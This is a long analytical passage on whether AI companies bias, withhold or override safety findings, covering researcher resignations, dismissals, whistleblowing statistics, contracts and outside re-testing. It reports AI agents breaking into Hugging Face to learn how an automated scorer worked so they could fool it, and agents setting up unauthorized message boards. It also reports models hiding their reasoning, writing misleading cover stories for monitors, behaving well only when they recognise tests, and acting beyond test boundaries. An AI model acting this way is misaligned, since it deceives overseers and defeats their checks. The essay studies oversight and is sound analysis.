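Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025, complained about economic rather than safety research, but the same question applies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes a *WIRED* report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. Cunningham wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who was known for political damage control. The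 team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI told *WIRED* that the team did rigorous work on both AI's benefits and the disruption it might cause. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself bringing AI into the world. This is a reasonable ambition for a company, but as a publishing rule it would delay bad news more than good, since a study showing that AI saves time doesn't need a solution.

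The reporting line shows only that Lehane had an opportunity to influence the research. A list of the team's finished studies would be much more useful. If the team had published nine of its ten finished studies of time savings but only one of its ten on job losses, it would be hard to explain the difference by quality alone. Even then, executives might have read all twenty, so the list would be evidence of withholding rather than override.

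Someone can resign over publishing rules and still think some of them are legitimate. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can), resigned in October 2024 and said the publishing constraints had "become too much". But he also considered some constraints reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded his team and put its economic researchers under the new chief economist. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized Helen Toner, then a board member whose job was to oversee him, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

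### Warnings that managers did not act on

The best-known complaint of this kind came from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership for some time, according to Fortune (2025). He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but reporters later found that the team never received it. In his reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

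Leike's objections reached the people in charge, but he didn't name a test result that they rejected, and a shortage of computing power stops a team from producing results. His statement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI neglected some research questions than that it overrode a finding. The company broke a promise to its researchers, which is a serious complaint, but breaking a promise is different from overriding a finding.

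Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, made a claim that others could check. He told the *New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that some of them had used an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

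Reporters could pursue this claim because it named a company, a product, a place and a rule. But it describes a skipped review. The board couldn't have reached a conclusion about tests it hadn't heard of, so Microsoft had no finding to override.

A claim of override would need to be about as specific as Kokotajlo's and concern a result, for example "on March 3 we told the head of product that the filter failed in 40% of tests, and she launched on March 5". None of the best-known resignations from AI companies came with a public statement like that. Departing researchers may not know of such a case, or they may know of one but believe they can't legally describe it.

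### Complaints about speed and values

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and Tech Brew (2026) quotes him on "pressures to set aside what matters most".

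These phrases could describe a manager ignoring a dangerous test result, a team dropping a study to meet a deadline, or Sharma spending less time than he wanted on poetry, which he planned to study. An outsider should therefore hesitate to read an override into them. Sharma's job makes the letter more intriguing, but the letter lacks the details needed to tell which of these he meant.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's responses. According to Tech Brew, Hitzig worried that financial pressure would erode those promises. Her concern is a prediction about incentives, and the same incentives could lead a company to bias its research or to ignore it.

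Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warnings. OpenAI's agents carried out that hack, so his alarm was partly about the whole industry and is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's own findings are sound.

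NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in Anthropic vested. Giving up a large sum is good evidence that he meant what he said, and it makes it less plausible that he wanted publicity for his employer's products. But a sincere person can misjudge a risk, so sincerity doesn't help to distinguish a biased finding from an overridden one.

### The writer of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson's resignation is especially relevant to judging OpenAI's published findings because he led the writing of them. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. On October 3, 2026, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

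Robinson is better placed than anyone else outside OpenAI to say whether its system cards were accurate. In the passages that news reports quote from his essay, he writes that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care, but he doesn't dispute the accuracy of its reports. He objects to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

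In an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. But he argued that AI agents now act in the world, so they need far more safety and rigor than models did even a few months earlier. Someone could believe that all 12 of his older reports were accurate and still think OpenAI was unprepared for its next model, so his objection doesn't retract them.

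He does question what some of the tests can show. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes his concern that models may behave well only when they recognize a test. In that case, a system card could report every score correctly and still leave readers too confident. This is the closest he comes to saying the findings were wrong. Other companies and independent evaluators have the same problem, however, so it isn't clear evidence that OpenAI's interests caused it.

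Another of his criticisms is closer to an allegation of override. Sina's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), which relays a *Business Insider* report, describes his view that OpenAI's actions on safety don't match its words. A company that publishes a warning can't claim it didn't know about the danger. But the essay's criticism is about culture, and the coverage doesn't identify a launch that managers approved despite a specific safety result.

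Robinson's silence about the reports' accuracy is only moderate evidence that they were accurate. He may have kept quiet about errors because a false report would reflect badly on him as well as on OpenAI. He may also have been unable to notice some errors. The person who writes up a test can see that a conclusion overstates a score, but may not see that the testers gave the model poor tools. His silence is therefore stronger evidence against spin and omissions, which he was well placed to spot, than against weak tests.

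Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change from inside but found it next to impossible at the company's pace. His colleagues were so busy building and testing systems that they had little time for anything larger, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. This could plausibly introduce bias through the choice of method, because tired people tend to reuse last month's test even if they suspect that it has stopped working.

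Playtech adds that Robinson hired a public relations firm, and that some people have accused departing AI researchers of coordinating to spread distrust and encourage government intervention. Those researchers deny it. Hiring help to deal with reporters is a weak reason to dismiss him. If people did coordinate their statements, though, an outsider shouldn't count each one as separate evidence.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, but it doesn't really answer Robinson's argument that the company needs to prevent such problems before its tests reveal them.

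### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At about the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argued that people close to the risks need to be able to work openly with each other and with outside experts. They and OpenAI give very different accounts of what happened:

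| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
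| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |

In an October 9 statement reprinted by Financial Express, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

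Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose its specific reasons. Korbak says he received his reason only orally. The letter mentions a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them. They deny being the source of an article in *The Information* about OpenAI's use of less monitorable designs. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

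Outsiders therefore don't know which documents the researchers allegedly shared, who received them, which policies applied at the time, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from other people. The last point would be especially useful to know, because retaliation would look much less likely if OpenAI had dismissed employees with no interest in safety policy for similar violations.

A higher rate of dismissals among safety researchers wouldn't alone prove retaliation, because their work involves unusual contact with outside organizations. If they talk to outsiders about sensitive matters ten times as often as other employees do, a policy on sharing information would catch them roughly ten times as often, even if the company enforced it fairly. But such a policy also gives managers a convenient reason to dismiss a critic.

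OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. He said he had warned the board about weak security, and that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. OpenAI said his security concerns didn't lead to his dismissal. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first employees to be pushed out under suspicious circumstances. She may have had cases like this in mind, but she didn't name any.

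Even if the dismissals were retaliation, they wouldn't show that OpenAI had biased or overridden a finding. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues don't accuse the company of either. They write that employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the week of the dismissals, and describe the Hugging Face investigation as one of their proudest achievements.

The letter mentions that Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of the drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models", which might still help to judge the release of GPT-6 Astra. If he reported the cause before September 3 and advised delaying the launch, there would be a specific finding and an adviser who opposed the decision. The letter doesn't give a date for this work or mention that he advised a delay. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the date and the recommendations.

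The letter asks AI companies not to proceed with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI wrote that it agreed preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, including its own. In that statement, OpenAI supports the goal but doesn't promise to stop if competitors go ahead.

The dismissals may also make future testimony rarer. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI may have had good reasons, but employees who don't know them can't tell which conversations are safe to have. An outsider should therefore read less into the silence of OpenAI's staff after October 2026 than before it.

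### A thousand names and two dozen anonymous sources

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety could catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to KJZZ. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. The 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked companies to protect employees who criticize them, had 13 signatories, several of them anonymous.

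The size of the 2026 letter is decent evidence that OpenAI hadn't hired only optimists. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is also easier than objecting alone, because a company can't readily replace all of them. But a call to slow down doesn't identify a bad test or an ignored result. Some signatories may have trusted all of OpenAI's findings and wanted more time because of them. The letter also wasn't purely a protest against management, since Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace its development.

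In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees disagree about whether researchers can fix this, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

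If these accounts are accurate, the tests are producing alarming results, which is evidence that the research program is not biased toward reassurance. Companies may be withholding some of these results, though they may reasonably need time to understand an unreleased model before publishing anything.

The employees' complaints about their executives suggest two different failures. Some fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which would be an override, though it hasn't happened yet. Others say that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. If the executives don't understand the findings, the problem is at the internal report stage, and they might sincerely believe that a reckless launch is safe.

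OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even when this costs it money. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training in order to improve security. These answers show that both companies recognize the problem. Their executives have also publicly expressed concerns fairly close to those of their employees. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

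The number of sources is hard to interpret because the article doesn't say how many had seen results themselves, and some of them work outside the two companies. Twenty-five people who each ran a different test would be far stronger evidence than twenty-five who heard about the same test.

The report is more useful than most testimony because its sources spoke before any decision to release the models. After a disaster, people may remember their vague unease as a clear warning. If either company later releases one of these models, an investigator can ask which results existed in November, whether executives had read them, and what had changed since.

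### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

It is hard to judge how reassuring it is when nobody at a company alleges an override, because there are no statistics on overridden safety findings. However, economists have studied who exposes corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases with an outside detector, more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators exposed about 13% each.

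Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. US law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, and the government pays for much of the country's health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. They also had reasons to keep quiet, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

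These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated how many remain hidden:

1. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, so its clients had to find new auditors.
2. The new auditors, and everyone else, had good reason to inspect those companies closely.
3. Suppose this revealed older frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny revealed them at 1% of similar companies. (These two numbers are only an illustration.)
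4. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of what was there. It caught less than a third if the closer inspection also missed some.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

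Combining the two papers gives a rough idea of how much an outsider can learn from employees' silence. If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose only about 6% of all frauds. If they exposed overrides at the same rate and never made a false allegation, an outsider who began with a 50% probability of override and heard nothing from employees should lower it to about 49%.

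The comparison with fraud could overstate or understate how likely AI researchers are to speak up. Overriding a safety finding usually isn't a crime, so employees have less reason to report it and can seldom expect a reward. But AI researchers talk publicly about their work far more than accountants do, and some of them believe that everyone's life is at stake. Even if they were five times as likely to speak up as employees in fraud cases, their silence would lower the probability of an override only from 50% to about 42%.

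### Contracts and shares

Contracts can make silence even less informative. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also restricted them from revealing that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said his shares were worth most of his family's wealth. After *Vox* reported on the practice, OpenAI released former employees from the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

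Suppose ten people know about an override and each independently has a 5% chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If a contract lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance of any disclosure falls to about 10%. An outsider who initially thinks an override is 50% likely and hears nothing should lower that estimate to 37% without the contract, but only to 47% with it. So an outsider needs to know what former employees have signed before treating their silence as reassuring.

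Most companies use ordinary confidentiality terms, which usually allow a person to express an opinion but not to reveal an unpublished result. Former employees can therefore say that a company is reckless without being able to give the example that would show why. This may be one reason so many resignation letters are vague. But someone who has no example can also cite confidentiality, and readers can't tell which is the case.

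Owning shares can discourage employees from speaking out even without a restrictive contract, because bad publicity may lower the share price. An employee who expects to become rich when the company goes public has a reason to stay quiet until then. Once employees can easily sell their shares, they have less money to lose by leaving. Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq may therefore make its employees freer to criticize it. The listing also lets them complain to the SEC, which can reward people who report that a company has misled investors.

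California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects AI employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. The protection covers reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but doesn't extend in the same way to an essay in a magazine. If employees use these channels, the authorities may learn about an override long before the public does, and an outsider who sees no public complaint could wrongly conclude that nobody reported it.

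### Who remains to complain

Safety researchers who disagree with a company often leave, which makes its remaining staff look more content. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI employees working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. Suppose 15 of the original 30 thought the company was ignoring serious risks, and 12 of those 15 were among the 14 who left. The share who thought so would fall from 50% to 19%, even though nobody had changed their mind and the company was no safer.

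People who leave also become worse witnesses over time. Leike could describe OpenAI's priorities in early 2024, but he had no inside knowledge of its tests of GPT-6 Astra two years later. He had also joined Anthropic, a competitor. Current employees have up-to-date knowledge, but they also have the most to lose by speaking.

Biased research may produce no complaints, because nobody has to ignore a warning. Morganroth, the heart-drug researcher, already held his views when drug companies began paying him, so a journalist who interviewed his whole team might have found only people proud of their work.

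The researchers who ran the faulty biology quiz could also truthfully tell a reporter that nobody had ignored their warnings. It might be more useful to ask them which tests they wanted to run but couldn't, or when they last checked how the script scored a refusal.

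## Independent re-testing and outside investigations

Outsiders who repeat a company's test can find a fault that its own researchers may never notice, even if no one inside the company complains. If outsiders ask the same question about the same version of a product and get a worse result, the company's finding becomes suspect. This doesn't prove bias, because an honest mistake would have the same effect.

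Bias in a company's result is less likely if outsiders get the same result. That doesn't show that the finding was overridden, because an override also requires a decision that went against it. If an outside laboratory repeated the volunteer trial from the biology example and got the same result, that would show that the memo was right, but not that the head of product had read it before she launched.

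Both inferences hold only if the outsiders studied what they thought they were studying. A company that provides the data can mislead them about this, even by accident.

### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, then called Facebook, invited academics to run experiments on its platforms with its own researchers. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. Meta's employees handled the raw data.

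Guess and colleagues (2023) describe one of these experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* More than 23,000 Facebook users took part for three months from late September 2020. Some saw posts in chronological order, newest first, while a control group kept Facebook's ranking algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site. The share of their feed that came from untrustworthy sources was about 69% higher than in the control group. But their political attitudes and knowledge didn't change significantly.

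In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) challenged a conclusion readers could easily draw from the experiment, that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. Around the election, Facebook made dozens of emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud, so for much of the experiment the control group was using an unusually strict version. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that misinformation's share of what users saw fell by at least 24% during this period.

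As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological group saw 169 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the control group, and the emergency changes had cut the control group's number by 24%. The normal algorithm would then have shown about 132, and the difference would shrink from 69% to 28%. To eliminate the difference, the changes would have had to remove about 41% of these posts, and they covered only part of the three months. The critique therefore probably weakens the comparison without reversing it. The same objection applies to the result on attitudes, because the normal algorithm might affect people more than the emergency version did.

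Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said their paper had already warned that a different algorithm might give different ones. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Both answers are fair but incomplete. Newspapers had reported some of the measures in November 2020, but the paper's comparison didn't account for the measures, and the people who knew exactly which changes were running on which day worked at Meta.

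Meta had an obvious reason to fight election misinformation, and there is no sign that it made the changes to influence the experiment. The finding was accurate for an unusual period but misled people when they applied it to ordinary ones. Michael Wagner, an independent academic observer of the project, considered the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model.

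An AI company could create the same problem by tightening its monitoring while assessors are visiting. The assessors could check for this if they had a dated list of changes to the model and its safeguards.

### Rivals test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on August 27. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

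Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users wanted help with something harmful. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models handled conflicting instructions well and usually recognized when they were unsure of a fact. They did less well at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's training. They did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others.

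A company has a reason to make its competitor look bad, so its favorable findings about that competitor deserve the most weight. Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by announcing that o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude. Some of the criticism also fits what the companies had already admitted. Anthropic found some sycophancy in both companies' models four months after OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

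But OpenAI and Anthropic did not repeat each other's tests. If OpenAI's jailbreaks work on Claude and Anthropic's own don't, Anthropic may have chosen weak ones, or OpenAI may have thought of something new. Each company could check for bias better by rerunning the exact tests in the other's system cards and then adding its own. The results also covered older models. By the time they appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, which the companies said were improvements.

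### A government test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026, it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, and did so in three of ten attempts.

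Anthropic had similarly written in its system card that the model could by itself attack small company networks with weak defenses. AISI noted that its simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say how the model would do against a well-protected network.

This agreement is useful because skeptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger as advertising. AISI had no product to sell, so its result makes such bias less likely for this ability. The result doesn't confirm Anthropic's other findings, such as how often the model disobeys instructions. There is also no obvious sign that Anthropic overrode the finding, since it restricted the model instead of releasing it widely.

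A re-test also has to cover the version the company launches. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. That is better than giving them only an early version, which is all Apollo had when it gave its advice on Claude Opus 4, because the assessors can check whether a problem in an early version is still present in the final candidates.

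### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also check a company's reasoning without repeating its tests. Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess dangers such as a model sabotaging the company's work, and has let METR read fuller versions. METR judged that the evidence in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage was clear and reasonably complete, and that the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, was also fairly positive about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but suggested more analysis in places.

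METR was much less satisfied with what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about automated R&D, the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to manage. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

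According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It hadn't missed decisive private evidence, so the dispute was about whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. This suggests spin or honest overconfidence rather than an override, though the conclusion could still have been correct.

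Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a rare comparison, because METR read both the public and private versions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets out the difference in wording:

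- In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.
- METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 when Anthropic knew its estimate was nearly 2. This looks like a mild case of withholding. The internal estimate seems sound, but the public version left out how close and how uncertain it was.

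The gap between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing as a measurement. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own estimate of about 2, from a separate assessment, varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Small differences matter mainly when a company's rules attach consequences to a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

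If Anthropic's staff had concluded that the models were over the threshold and managers had carried on as if they weren't, that would be strong evidence of an override, but METR didn't report this. METR's own staff hadn't expected much acceleration either, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so a cautious reading of the evidence inside Anthropic could have been sincere. Their low expectations also make it less likely that METR found the acceleration because it hoped to.

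METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster. That is a decent reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome ones, but the public has to take the evidence for them largely on trust.

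### Two accounts of the Hugging Face hack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went further than a review, because outsiders examined raw records of what a company's agents had done. OpenAI published a report on August 26. The same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their own, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood also hosts the investigators' report, so an outsider should count METR's and Redwood's publications as one account.

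The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read messages the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer run it either.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was good for studying the attackers but poor for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack, because those agents were less likely to match the search. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. They estimated that these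 agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If the investigators had stopped after the two days originally planned, their conclusions would have depended on a sample that OpenAI had picked.

OpenAI set most of the terms:

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI chose June 26 to July 13, although agents compromised more of its own systems afterward |
| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the agents did and why, including one added at OpenAI's request |
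| Excluded | Whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training caused it, how well safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The accounts differ most on the agents' goal. According to early public descriptions, the agents broke in to find the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI let the investigators publish this conclusion, even though it makes the incident more worrying for anyone who relies on automated scoring.

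On many other points, neither report can be used to confirm the other. OpenAI based its report partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators relied on data and explanations from OpenAI. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. For example, OpenAI estimated that the message board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through one of its internal systems. The investigators' impression was consistent with this, but they hadn't checked it carefully.

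The investigators were unusually open about how dependence on OpenAI affected them. They wrote that worry that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again had influenced their judgment while they drafted it and negotiated redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Two days later, one of them called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk. A personal post would probably be blunter than a report, so the difference in tone doesn't show that OpenAI had softened the report.

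Several researchers said that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. This is outside the investigation's main subject, but it is the most important clue to whether there was an override. If staff knew about the tendency before the July test and recommended separating the agents better, and a manager went ahead without doing so, that could be an override. If staff discovered it only from old records after the attack, there was no finding to override. The report doesn't establish when staff found out or whom they told.

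A longer investigation could answer that. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident like this, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. A court might answer it sooner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety and citing the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents. A lawsuit could produce dated messages between staff and managers, which the investigators weren't there to look for.

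### When both sides make the same mistake

Outsiders often use the company's tools, which can make their results less independent. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and a guide to setting up the software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also advises evaluators on how to design valid tests. This help is useful because evaluators who set up a model badly will underestimate what it can do. But if the company's recommended setup has a flaw, everyone who follows the guide will reproduce it, just as a second laboratory that also counted irregular heartbeats would have approved the same deadly drugs.

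The Hugging Face investigators had too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Someone repeating their work with the same model might get the same answers because of the same flaws in the model.

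Company and outside tests can also both be wrong if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 20% of real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The company will measure a rate of about 2%, and so will an honest outsider with similar tests. Repeating those tests at a third laboratory would only increase confidence in the wrong number. AISI encountered a milder version of this problem in a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models could tell tests from real use when asked to.

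Better-disguised tests would help, as would comparing test results with records of real use, though usually only the company has those records. Even without deception, results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure a test reveals much beyond its own setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said testing gets less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

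Outside testers can also fail in the same practical ways as the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of the partners' cybersecurity tests. Independent testers' struggle to contain the same models is weak evidence that OpenAI's own failure was an honest error, because OpenAI knew its models better and had more time with them.

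### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could compare a finding with what managers did about it, which someone testing a model from outside can't do.

Negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. By late November, the terms varied a great deal:

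| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
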